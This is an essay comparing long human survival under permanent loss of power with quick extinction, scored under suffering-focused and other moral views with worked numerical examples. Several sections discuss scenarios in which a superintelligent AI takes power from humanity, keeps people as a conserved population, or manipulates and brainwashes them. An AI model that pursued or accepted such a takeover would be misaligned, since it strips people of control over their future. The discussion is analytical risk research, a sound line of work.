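# Human Survival under Lasting Constraint Compared with Extinction: Suffering-Focused and Other Moral Views

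## The two futures and the terms for comparing them

Constrained survival is a long future in which humans have no say over their collective affairs and others limit their technology. Quick extinction is the death of all humans within a short time, with no descendants. Population ethicists and researchers on global catastrophes have reason to compare the two, since some of the disasters they worry about lead to one or the other, and a measure against one can make the other more likely. A concrete version of the question is whether ten thousand years of human life without political power or technical progress would be better or worse than everyone dying this year.

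"Survival under lasting constraint" leaves open what the lives contain. It could describe a settled farming people who rarely think about the power above them, or a labour camp with no end date. Survival can seem obviously better than extinction in the first case and obviously worse in the second.

Either an AI or other humans could impose the constraint. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an AI far more capable than humans that takes power from them, creates a future of almost no value, and keeps *Homo sapiens* going much as people now conserve the giant panda. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) describes an oppressive human regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, leaving most people born afterwards in very poor conditions. The panda example stipulates that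 the future as a whole has almost no value, but this doesn't settle how well the conserved humans live, and much of the comparison depends on that.

### The parts of constraint

In constrained survival, humans have no political say, an outside power caps their technology, and their survival is secure. Each of these conditions can occur without the other two, though it is natural to imagine them together, because a power strong enough to rule everyone could probably also withhold dangerous tools and fend off disasters.

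People in an authoritarian state with first-rate laboratories have no say over their government, but no outside power caps their technology or guarantees that a war will not kill them. An outside cap can also fall on people who govern themselves. After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main supplier countries restricted nuclear exports to it and kept most of those restrictions until 2008, while Indian voters went on choosing their governments, except during the Emergency of the mid-1970s. Secure survival without either constraint does not yet exist, but a self-governing civilisation spread over many planets would have it, since no single disaster could reach everyone.

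*Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which people can improve their chance of survival by giving up some political say, with no cap on technology. Small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, lowering the value of civilisation at every future time by 5%. If extinction has a value of 0 and a future in which humanity survives without the world government has a value of 100, then rejecting the government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. The safer option is therefore worse, but only because the example assumes that the future's value is well above zero.

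Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar separation between biological survival, civilisational capacity and human agency, and decline to put the three on a common scale. Large, healthy and prosperous populations could be permanently powerless, while a catastrophe that killed most people might leave the survivors able to recover. Their account of agency also helps clarify what having "no say" means. To have agency, people need a practical ability, through their institutions, to shape the aims that matter, challenge decisions and change the arrangements, but they need not supervise every machine or understand every system. A population that votes for offices with no power to change anything would lack agency.

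It matters to keep the parts separate because they affect the comparison in different ways. A cap on technology affects how much disease and toil remain. A loss of say may be bad in itself, whatever its effect on welfare. Secure survival means more lives are lived under the arrangement, which is its best feature if those lives are good and its worst if they are wretched.

### Existential catastrophe

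The usual terms for disasters of this size come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In 2013 he defined an existential risk as one that threatens either "the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential to develop in desirable ways. An existential catastrophe is the extinction or loss itself.

Bostrom sorted these catastrophes into four classes by reference to technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible:

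- In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity.
- In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it.
- In flawed realisation, humanity reaches maturity in a form that is dismally and irremediably flawed.
- In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them.

The category that constrained survival falls into depends on who imposes the constraint and what they achieve. If the rulers keep everyone below maturity, including themselves, the result is permanent stagnation. If they reach maturity but keep the rest of humanity behind, the result looks more like flawed realisation. "Earth-originating intelligent life" can include AI, so if a ruling AI built a civilisation full of flourishing minds, the outcome might not count as an existential catastrophe at all, however the humans lived. Greaves similarly points out that the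 extinction of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if intelligent, sentient successors do well.

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) sorts the catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia in which civilisation stands but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord divides dystopias into three kinds by how many of the people living in them want them, and the EA Forum's entry on dystopia gives examples of each. Nobody wants the first kind, an undesired dystopia. Scott Alexander imagined one with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate the system, but it lasts because no one can safely be the first to stop. Some people want the second kind, an enforced dystopia, as in George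 Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* or, on a local scale, North Korea. Most people want the third kind, a desired dystopia. Bostrom's example is a society that hands over its activities to digital minds that turn out not to be conscious, until nobody remains for whom things could go well or badly.

Humans living under lasting constraint might be content with it if they had known nothing else, although constrained survival is easiest to picture as an enforced dystopia. If the power in charge is not human, every human could dislike the constraint without any human enforcing it, a case that does not fit neatly into Ord's scheme.

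Both definitions refer to lost potential. Greaves asks what "potential" means and shows that the answer changes which events qualify. If it means the value of the best future still possible, little potential is lost when a global dictatorship takes over that will very probably last until humans die out but has about a 1% chance of being overthrown, because the best future is still open. Expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities, would be low after the takeover. If a free future is worth 100 and the dictatorship 5, it would be just under 6. Greaves thinks that such a takeover is plainly an existential catastrophe, and concludes that "potential" has to mean expected value if the definition is to work.

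The resulting test takes premature extinction as its benchmark. Write E for the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value if the event C happens, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and without pain. Then C is an existential catastrophe when

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90%, and allows that 50% would also be reasonable.

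A second case from Greaves shows how to calculate E(C). A dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and its subjects still hope to overthrow it. If they discovered the truth, their estimate of the future would fall sharply, even though the takeover had already done the damage. So E(C) should reflect what an event would cause, not what it would merely reveal. In constrained survival, the catastrophe can therefore lie far in the past while people still rationally expect to recover from it.

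This test, like Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, puts extinction and constrained survival into one class without ranking them. Suppose E is 100, E(X) is 0 and α is 90%. Any event that leaves an expected value below 10 then qualifies. That includes a dull but tolerable constrained future worth 5, extinction at 0 and a future of torment at −60. The class is even wider than that. According to the EA Forum's entry, classical utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and subtracts suffering, might count a world as a dystopia even if everyone permanently lived as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries, because so much more was attainable. Such a world has a missing good, meaning that it lacks something valuable, while the world of torment has a positive bad, meaning something whose presence makes it worse than nothing. Ord's phrase "little or no value" describes only the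 first condition. Bostrom's 2013 chart of risks included "hellish" as a possible level of severity, but Sotala and Gloor (2017) observe in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that Bostrom placed no concrete outcome there.

The benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is very bad, which Greaves grants is controversial. Some people think that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone. Others give strong priority to reducing suffering, or believe that humans do so much harm to other species that the world would be better off without them. People with these views would need a different benchmark, though Greaves expects that even they would want to call a permanent totalitarian takeover a catastrophe. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the research field that grew up around these definitions, argues that they can hide moral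 assumptions and proposes studying how extinction might happen separately from whether it would be bad. That separation seems right for comparing constrained survival with extinction, because someone who starts by calling both existential catastrophes has already accepted a valuation of extinction and still has no ranking of the two.

### Worse for whom, worse overall, or wrong

"Worse" has at least three meanings in this debate, and readers can easily mistake an argument that a future is worse in one sense for an argument that it is worse in another.

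One outcome can be worse than another for particular people. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) lays out the choice between survival and extinction as two worlds. One group of people exists in both, and a second group exists only if humanity survives. Roberts gives each person a level of wellbeing in each world where they exist, and an asterisk in any world where they never exist. In the first group, a woman of forty who would die this year under extinction but at eighty under constrained survival loses forty years to extinction, so survival is better for her unless those years would be bad. People in the second group have only an asterisk under extinction, which is different from a wellbeing level of zero. Philosophers disagree about whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never having existed.

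Almost everyone in the comparison belongs to that second group, the people not yet born. If the population held steady at eight billion and people lived for eighty years, about a hundred million people would be born each year, or about a trillion over ten thousand years. The people alive today would make up less than one percent of the total.

An outcome can also be worse overall, whether or not it is worse for anyone in particular. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, to whom Roberts is responding, has the intuition that extinction would be the worst of all practically possible outcomes. By contrast, antinatalists, the first camp in Roberts's survey, think it bad to bring people into existence and rank the world with the extra people as worse than the world without them.

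Finally, whether it is wrong to bring about an outcome is a separate question from how bad the outcome is. An asteroid that killed everyone might be the worst thing that ever happened, but nobody would have done wrong. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, lists four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. Finneron-Burns argues that only the last two count under contractualism, which judges conduct by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The first two might still matter when ranking outcomes, but on this view they would not make it wrong to cause extinction.

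Knutsson and Vinding (2024) point out in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* that a person can deny that anything is good in itself and still hold that destroying things is wrong. So even a sound argument that constrained survival would be worse than extinction would not settle what anyone may do about it.

### Suffering-focused ethics, the zero level and s-risk

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of views that give reducing suffering priority over creating happiness or other goods. According to Knutsson and Vinding, a view can be more or less suffering-focused. The main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort. Defenders of these views argue partly from urgency, since leaving someone in agony when help is possible is a grave failure, while leaving a contented person without some extra pleasure seems to be no failure at all. Most of these views allow that other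 things matter as well, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016). They are central to the comparison because extinction, once the dying is over, contains no human suffering, while ten thousand years of human life would certainly contain some.

How much that weighs against survival depends partly on the zero level, the level of lifetime welfare above which a life is worth living. Sotala and Gloor use a very simple version, counting a predominantly happy life as +1, never existing as 0, and a predominantly unhappy life as −1. If unhappy lives outnumber happy ones, the outcome is worse than nobody existing. They call this a net suffering outcome when it holds at some point in time, and a pan-generational one when it holds across all the lives that will ever be lived. The count is crude because it ignores how happy or unhappy each life is, so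 sixty mildly pleasant lives and forty lives of torture add up to +20.

There is some evidence that people recognise conditions below zero. Sotala and Gloor cite a survey of hospital patients with severe illness, most of whom rated being unable to get out of bed, or depending on a feeding tube, as worse than death. But the patients were judging imagined conditions, and a condition late in life differs from a whole life, so the survey is of little help in placing the zero level for people born under constraint.

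Knutsson and Vinding reject the idea of a zero level. In their view, lives are either flawed or flawless, nothing is better than flawless, and empty space is flawless too. It follows that no future, however pleasant, could be better in itself than an empty one. They add that their suffering-focused position does not depend on this view, and many who share the position do not accept it.

An s-risk, or suffering risk, is a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, which Sotala and Gloor define as "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Constrained survival would probably not meet this definition, because the suffering on Earth so far includes that of animals over hundreds of millions of years, and one species living on one planet for ten thousand years is unlikely to exceed that total, let alone vastly. It could still be a pan-generational net suffering outcome,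 worse than an empty world on many views. Sotala and Gloor consider a much larger future, with minds spread across tens of millions of galaxies. At that scale, an s-risk could come about under a free and powerful humanity if even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions.

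## What life under lasting constraint could be like

Humans under lasting constraint could live in comfort, hunger or terror. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026), a paper on how a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) might treat people, lists several possibilities. The superintelligence could, for example, be a benevolent dictator that governs humans for their own benefit, or a zookeeper that keeps some of them alive and more or less cared for. Which future to expect depends largely on what rulers would do with people whose work they don't need.

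### Comfort without power

In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Nesov (2025) argues that AIs in control would probably treat people well. If AI development continues on its present course, Nesov expects humanity to keep control of only a small allotment of resources and to live about as well as that allotment permits.

The argument starts from two ways humans harm animals. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of people getting something useful from them. Wild species die out where saving them is expensive or difficult to coordinate, or where the species itself does damage. Nesov thinks neither cause of harm would apply to humans under a mature superintelligence. Machines would do every kind of work better than humans, so nobody would gain from working people hard, the way rulers worked conquered populations and the lower classes. Keeping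 humans alive would also take only a tiny share of the available resources, since by Nesov's figure a civilisation from Earth could reach and settle about 4 billion galaxies.

The AIs also wouldn't save much by providing for humans badly. In the long run they would be limited by matter and energy but have plenty of skill, so once they had set aside resources for humans, they could make life close to the best those resources allow. The lasting loss would come from how small that share is. Humans could never grow into minds as powerful as those in charge, and in the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere, a small share would mean shorter lives.

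All this assumes that AIs would have slight goodwill towards humans. Nesov compares this to human concern for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which people probably wouldn't let die out or suffer if protecting it took almost no resources and was completely safe. AIs might pick up that much concern for humans from training on human writing, or from partly successful attempts to give them human values. They would also have to keep their values from drifting. Nesov accepts that the argument fails without this goodwill, because an AI that cared nothing for humans would gain nothing by using even a tiny amount of resources on them.

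Readers of the post doubted that slight goodwill would be enough. One borrowed an analogy about a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures a star's light. Leaving a gap wide enough to light the Earth would use about as small a share of the builders' resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, but billionaires don't give that much to everyone who could use it. The same reader mentioned an exception, that Jeff Bezos recovered Apollo 11 engines from the sea floor for the Smithsonian, but noted that the patron chooses what to save and in what form. For humans the form might be a stored brain scan. Nesov replied that humanity as a whole is a more conspicuous cause than any one person in need.

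Another reader called the arrangement a fragile balance, in which humans would die out if the AIs valued them slightly less than other uses of the same resources, and would get a share of power if the AIs valued them slightly more. This seems overstated if Nesov is right that keeping humans alive would take almost no resources while sharing power would mean giving up a great deal. A wide range of attitudes would then lead to neither extinction nor shared power. The range is narrower early on, when the Earth's surface is the nearest supply of building material and an AI in a hurry might want all of it. Nesov grants that the intention to preserve humanity would have to form in time, and that a stingy AI might even let everyone die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and cultural records. Nesov would count that as humanity surviving, though the people alive at the time would experience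 it as quick extinction.

The argument also covers only one motive for mistreating people, which is to get something from them using fewer resources. A third reader wondered whether a superintelligence might find humans interesting and want to see how far they could go. Such an AI would have a use for people, and it might mistreat them, as some experimenters have mistreated their subjects.

Nesov roughly estimates a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humans gain a significant part of the reachable universe, and a 1% chance of s-risks in a broad sense, which leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment. These numbers are guesses and aren't based on a model.

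People in the comfortable case might still run their own lives. Nesov's follow-up, *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, argues that a decision remains a person's own even if a greater mind foresees it or carries it out, just as it does in a world where physics determines everything. A reader replied that people would defer to the AI and never develop the skills needed to run their own lives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a related danger, in which people are safe and well provided for but lack purpose because machines do everything better. It calls this an ikigai risk, after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. Lacking purpose would make comfortable lives less good by removing something good from them, but it would be far from torment.

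### Neglect

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) also start from the prospect that machines will replace human work, but they expect a much worse outcome. They argue that economies and states have served ordinary people tolerably well mostly because they depended on those people. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so firms have had to attract workers and please customers. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even autocrats have needed enough people willing to staff the police. States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when this need weakens. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes can pay off the army and the elite and ignore most other people.

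This could happen without anyone seizing power. A firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that hands decisions to AI, and a country that does the same risks falling behind its rivals. Governments could tax the machines and share out the proceeds, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while some essential work still required humans, people would keep some bargaining power.

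Life under lasting constraint could be fairly mild. Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a world in which people live on investments or state payments, perhaps better than they do today, while their share of wealth and influence shrinks towards nothing. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but have little influence over the states around them.

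In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. Machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making things that only humans buy. Some goods might stay plentiful because thinking would be cheap, including virtual worlds full of AI characters and drugs that produce pleasant moods, so a person could have unlimited entertainment but too little food. Without any ban on technology, sick people would be in much the same position as under one, because they would go without treatments they couldn't afford or that nobody made any more.

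Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could end in extinction, so it is hard to picture ten thousand years of severe neglect unless something stopped the decline partway, such as a protected allotment of land and energy. Someone would have to want to protect that allotment, so the scenario again depends on Nesov's premise of slight goodwill.

The two accounts agree that people would become useless to those in power, and differ mainly over who would hold that power. Nesov imagines AIs coordinated enough to settle on looking after humans and stick to it. Kulveit and colleagues imagine competing firms, states and AI systems, where any that spend resources on people for those people's own sake lose ground to those that don't. Slight goodwill would probably be enough to keep humans provided for in Nesov's scenario, but under such competition it might not keep any farmland from buyers who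 want it for data centres.

### Rule by fear

Rulers who want something from people could be far more dangerous than rulers who don't. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI* argues that a superintelligence is unlikely to want slaves, since slavery is a poor way to extract physical or mental work. It lists subtler methods, such as "happy pills", manipulation and brainwashing. Human rulers might want things that machines can't supply, such as deference or revenge on a hated group. They might also keep fearing a revolt long after it had any chance of success.

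Past tyrants had to show some restraint because they needed their subjects to work and their soldiers to obey. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could remove both needs. A ruler with automated surveillance and weapons would not depend on soldiers who might refuse orders, and one with automated factories could imprison half the population without losing any output.

A regime can rule by fear by hurting a few people and making sure the others know. At the start of 1950, Soviet labour camps and colonies held about 2.5 million prisoners, roughly 1.4% of the population. Many more people feared the camps than were in them, and most of those outside still had families, friends and some good days. In a future like this, most of people's time could be tolerable and a small share of it terrible, and an average would give little idea of how bad that share was.

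### The level at which technology stops

How well people live under any of these rulers depends a great deal on how much medicine they have. For most of history, about half of all children died before adulthood, compared with about 4% who die before fifteen today.

At the life expectancy usual in 1800, about 30 years, a steady population of one billion, roughly the world's population then, has some 33 million births a year, and about 17 million children die each year. With 75-year lives and today's child mortality, the same population has only 13 million births a year, and about half a million children die. If conditions were frozen at the earlier level for ten thousand years, about 160 billion more children would die than if they were frozen at the later one.

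It also causes a great deal of pain. Surgeons generally operated on conscious patients until ether was publicly demonstrated in Boston in 1846. The novelist Fanny Burney had a breast removed in Paris in 1811 with only a wine cordial to dull the pain. In a letter to her sister, she described screaming throughout the incision, in an operation that lasted twenty minutes including the dressing. Under a cap set at the level of 1800, every patient who needed surgery would have to choose between having it while conscious and going without it, for as long as the cap lasted.

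If technology were capped at its 2026 level for ten thousand years, people would still have anaesthetics and vaccines, but they would also still have every painful disease that doctors can't treat now. Medicine would also become less effective. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics, so people who were forbidden to develop new ones would gradually lose their protection.

Rulers could be more selective, supplying cures while withholding weapons. Nesov's comfortable case depends on something like this. But the same laboratory methods can produce a vaccine or a pathogen, and a ruler worried about the pathogen might withhold both.

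### Do lives with little control fall below zero?

Nobody has surveyed a population that has lived under this kind of constraint for generations, and researchers mostly cannot survey the nearest cases. Independent pollsters cannot work freely in North Korea, for example. The available evidence comes from people who have lost control over their lives in other ways or who were asked to imagine bad conditions.

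People with locked-in syndrome have lost more control over their daily lives than most tyrants could take away. They are conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak, usually after a stroke in the brainstem, and many communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) asked 168 members of a French patients' association to rate their present wellbeing on a scale from −5, the worst period of their life, to +5, the best period before the illness. Ninety-one people replied, and 65 gave answers complete enough to use. Of those, 47 (72%) rated themselves at 0 or above, with a median of +3, and 18 (28%) rated themselves below 0, with a median of −4.

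Because 103 people are absent from the results, the share of the whole group who were happy could be anywhere from 28%, if all of those people were unhappy, to 89%, if all of them were happy. Bruno and colleagues think that most of the likely biases make the group look happier than it was. Those who replied but skipped the wellbeing questions were in more pain than the others, and patients needed a helper to fill in the form, which may have discouraged complaints. The sample was also less severely disabled than the name of the condition suggests, as about half had recovered some speech and 70% some movement in their limbs.

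Zero on this scale is the midpoint between a person's own best and worst times, which need not match the zero level. Someone with a blissful past could be at −1 and still be glad to be alive, while someone who had known only misery could rate a slightly less miserable year +3. The second case is more worrying for people born under constraint, since they would have no earlier freedom to compare with.

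The patients' answers about dying are also hard to interpret. Among those who answered, 58% did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped, including about half of the happy group. Yet only four of 59 wished for euthanasia, which was illegal in France. A person can apparently find life good enough to continue and still not want to be resuscitated.

Patients who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappy ones may have died sooner. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed the same 39 people from 2007 to 2013. According to a summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life at the end, and their level of disability in 2007 did not predict the result. This makes early deaths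 less likely to explain the whole pattern, although the study could follow only people who survived. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed the wider literature and notes that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives tend to assume.

These studies are decent evidence that people can lose nearly all physical control without finding their lives wretched. They are much weaker evidence about life under oppression or neglect. Most of Bruno and colleagues' patients lived at home with a partner, and 82% were comfortable with their personal relationships. Neither living at home nor having a partner distinguished the happy patients from the unhappy ones, but all of them depended on somebody's care, so the survey can't show how people would fare if those in charge of them were indifferent or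 cruel.

Health economists have looked for the zero level more directly. The EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire, rates a person's health at one of five levels of severity in each of five areas, such as mobility and pain, which makes 3,125 possible states. Researchers ask members of the public to value some of these states on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

The usual method is the time trade-off. If a respondent thinks ten years in some state are as good as four years in full health, the state gets a value of 0.4. If the respondent would rather die at once than live in the state, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and asks how many healthy years alone would be as good as all twenty. An answer of five means that the ten bad years cancel out five healthy ones, so the state's value is −0.5. The lowest possible answer is zero, which gives a value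 of −1.

Rowen and colleagues (2026), in *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 adults in this way, and their model gave the worst state a value of −0.567. Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, applied those values to the answers of 7,169 adults in a 2017 health survey and found that 1.2% were in states valued below zero. Even among people who called their health very bad, the average value was 0.243. The survey covered only private households, so it excluded people in care homes and other institutions, where severe illness is more common.

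These results depend heavily on method. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin and colleagues, 2018) combined time trade-offs with a second kind of task and put only 5.1% of the states below zero, compared with over a third in an older British set of values for a simpler questionnaire. When Cheng and colleagues scored the same 7,169 people with the 2018 values, the share of people below zero fell from 1.2% to 0.7%.

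The valuations show that many people regard some conditions as worse than being dead. Respondents were mostly imagining these conditions, so the valuations don't show that people living in them agree, and the case of the locked-in patients suggests how wrong imagination can be. People also may not mean "worse than being dead" literally, as *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* points out about permanent loss of cognitive capacities. And because the method can't produce a value below −1, it can't distinguish a year of agony that is as bad as a healthy year is good from one that is twenty times as bad, which is the difference suffering-focused writers care about most.

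A third approach is to ask people about their own lives. William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) reports a survey that asked people in the United States and India whether their lives contained more happiness than suffering. In both countries, only a minority said that suffering predominated. This evidence is more direct than the health valuations because people are judging lives they have actually led. But each respondent has to decide how much happiness makes up for a given amount of pain, and may not remember how bad the worst pain was. People in prison, in hospital or close to death are also less likely to answer surveys. The answers make it hard to maintain that people generally judge their own lives to be below zero, but they don't show how many lives would be below zero in a world with fewer freedoms and worse medicine.

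### The standard example

There is too little evidence to say how much good and bad time a constrained future would contain, but an example with definite numbers can show how different moral views would judge one. In the standard example, one billion people are alive at any time, each person lives for 75 years, and these conditions last for 10,000 years. That comes to 10 trillion person-years (years of one person's life) and about 133 billion lives, slightly more than common estimates of how many humans have ever been born.

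Good years make up 89% of this time, bad years 10% and unbearable years 1%. A good year counts as +1, a bad year as −1 and an unbearable year as −20, so twenty good years balance one unbearable year.

| Kind of time | Share | Person-years | Value per year | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 89% | 8.9 trillion | +1 | +8.9 trillion |
| Bad | 10% | 1 trillion | −1 | −1 trillion |
| Unbearable | 1% | 0.1 trillion | −20 | −2 trillion |
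| All | 100% | 10 trillion | +0.59 on average | +5.9 trillion |

The shares and the −20 are assumptions. The 1% for unbearable time is at least not outlandish. It is close to the share of English adults whom Cheng and colleagues found in states below zero, and to the share of the Soviet population in the camps in 1950, although many people in either group would not have called their whole year unbearable. The example also assumes 75-year lives, which nobody could expect with the medicine of 1800, so it covers only versions of constraint in which people have medicine close to today's.

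The example leaves open who suffers the unbearable time, and two variants fill this in.

In the concentrated variant, 1% of people endure all of the extreme suffering, from birth to death. They might be a persecuted caste, or people born with an agonising disease that the cap on technology leaves untreated. About 1.3 billion such people live over the 10,000 years, and each of their lives totals −1,500. The other 99% have only good and bad time, and if they share it evenly, each of their lives totals about +60.

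In the spread variant, everyone has about 67 good years, seven and a half bad years, and nine unbearable months, perhaps during a final illness without effective pain relief. Every life totals about +44, so nobody's life is below zero as a whole.

The two variants have the same total and average, and at any moment about ten million people in each are in an unbearable condition. In one variant the sufferers change from month to month, while in the other they are always the same people. Telling the two apart would require following individuals over time, because a count on a single day would not show the difference.

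The average would stay positive under moderate changes to the assumptions. If unbearable time replaced good time, its share would have to rise from 1% to just under 4% before the average fell to zero. In Nesov's comfortable future, the share might be close to zero and the average close to +1. Under a regime that ruled by fear and had no use for its subjects' work, the share could be well above 4%.

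## How suffering-focused views score the two futures

In the standard example, an average person-year contains 0.89 units of happiness and 0.30 units of suffering, of which 0.10 comes from bad years and 0.20 from unbearable years. Subtracting the suffering from the happiness gives +0.59, but suffering-focused views either don't subtract one from the other or do so differently.

In a 2013 essay, "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian", Toby Ord ordered suffering-focused views by how much weight they give happiness, from none to somewhat less than they give suffering. Magnus Vinding disputes much of the essay in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"*, but he keeps the classification and names philosophers who have defended something like each view. Extinction scores 0 on all of these views, leaving aside the suffering of dying.

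### Counting only suffering

Strict negative utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the least total suffering. It gives no weight to the 0.89, so constrained survival scores −0.30 per person-year, or −3 trillion over the full 10,000 years. Painless extinction scores 0 and therefore ranks higher. It would also rank higher than a single year of constrained survival, which scores −300 million.

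Such a view is usually based on the urgency of suffering, which the philosopher Karl Popper stressed. Popper also objected to putting pleasure and pain on one continuous scale, as if pain were a negative amount of pleasure. As Vinding points out, Popper was not a utilitarian of any kind and valued tolerance as well as the relief of suffering. A critic, R. N. Smart, named the view "negative utilitarianism" to attack it. Popper's point about urgency also does not imply the strict view, because a man's contentment might be worth something even if nobody has a duty to make him happier.

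Strict negative utilitarians' preference for extinction has very little to do with constraint. Suppose that one billion people live in freedom for the same 10,000 years, with excellent medicine, and that 98% of their time is good, 1.9% bad and 0.1% unbearable. Their suffering comes to 0.039 per person-year, about an eighth of the figure under constraint, but the total is still −390 billion, which is worse than extinction. If freedom let the population grow to ten billion, with the same mix of good and bad time, the total would be −3.9 trillion, compared with −3 trillion for the one billion people under constraint. Strict negative utilitarians would then prefer the rulers' population cap to freedom.

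In one of Ord's categories, happiness counts, but no amount of it can outweigh even the slightest suffering. Counting happiness this way doesn't change the comparison here, because it could only break a tie between two futures with equal suffering.

Many people find it absurd to give happiness no weight. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers a test case in which the same people exist in both outcomes, so the value of creating people is not at issue. In the first, everyone gets a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the second, one person is tortured for a century and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If the population is large enough, the pinpricks add up to more suffering than the torture, so strict negative utilitarianism favours the second outcome.

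Vinding answers in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* that the case works only against views on which many small pains can add up to something worse than torture, and plenty of suffering-focused thinkers deny that they can. Classical utilitarianism has the same problem, since it would accept a century of torture for one person if enough others each got a tiny net gain in pleasure. These are fair points about adding up small amounts, but they don't answer the objection to the strict view. Even when nobody is tortured, the strict view prefers a century of feeling nothing to a century of bliss with one pinprick. Vinding notes that Epicureans and many Buddhists would agree, because they regard a life free of pain as the best there is. Anyone who doesn't share that belief has little reason to accept the strict view's score for constrained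 survival.

### Counting suffering more heavily

A weighted view keeps the happiness in the sum but multiplies the suffering by a factor above one. With a factor of 2, the standard example scores 0.89 − 0.60 = +0.29 per person-year, so survival is better than extinction. With a factor of 5, it scores −0.61. The score changes sign at a factor of 0.89/0.30, or just under 3.

The constraint affects the verdict here. The free population, with 0.98 units of happiness and 0.039 of suffering, has a positive net value until suffering is weighted about 25 times as heavily as happiness. Someone who weights it ten times as heavily would therefore judge a long free future to be better than extinction and a long constrained one to be worse.

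The standard example already counts an unbearable year as twenty times as bad as a good year is good, so applying the factor may count the same concern twice. That would happen if someone chose −20 because they already give suffering extra moral weight. If the −20 only describes how intense the suffering is, a moral factor can sensibly go on top. A person could also reach the negative verdict with no factor, by thinking that an unbearable year is worse than −79, the value at which the 1% of unbearable time would cancel everything else.

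To study how ordinary people weigh suffering against happiness, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some happy and the rest unhappy. Participants said what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. In the first study, with 474 participants, the happy people constantly felt as if they were falling in love, and the unhappy people constantly felt as if they were being tortured. The second study used a scale from −100 to +100 and varied the intensity of the feelings. In the third, participants learned that the happiness and unhappiness were both mild and exactly equal in intensity, so that people in the imagined world would regard an hour of each as neutral overall.

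| Feelings of the happy and unhappy people | Average share of happy people required | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Falling in love; torture | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness; extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness; extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness; mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness; mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild and equally intense | 62% | 1.6 |

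Using the ratios as factors gives conflicting results. The standard example scores −0.04 with a factor of 3.1 and +0.41 with a factor of 1.6. The factor of 1.6 is the better guide to how much extra moral weight people give suffering, because participants in the first study may simply have thought torture more intense than falling in love. Participants also disagreed. In the third study, the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, which gives suffering almost no extra weight. The others must therefore have averaged more than 62%.

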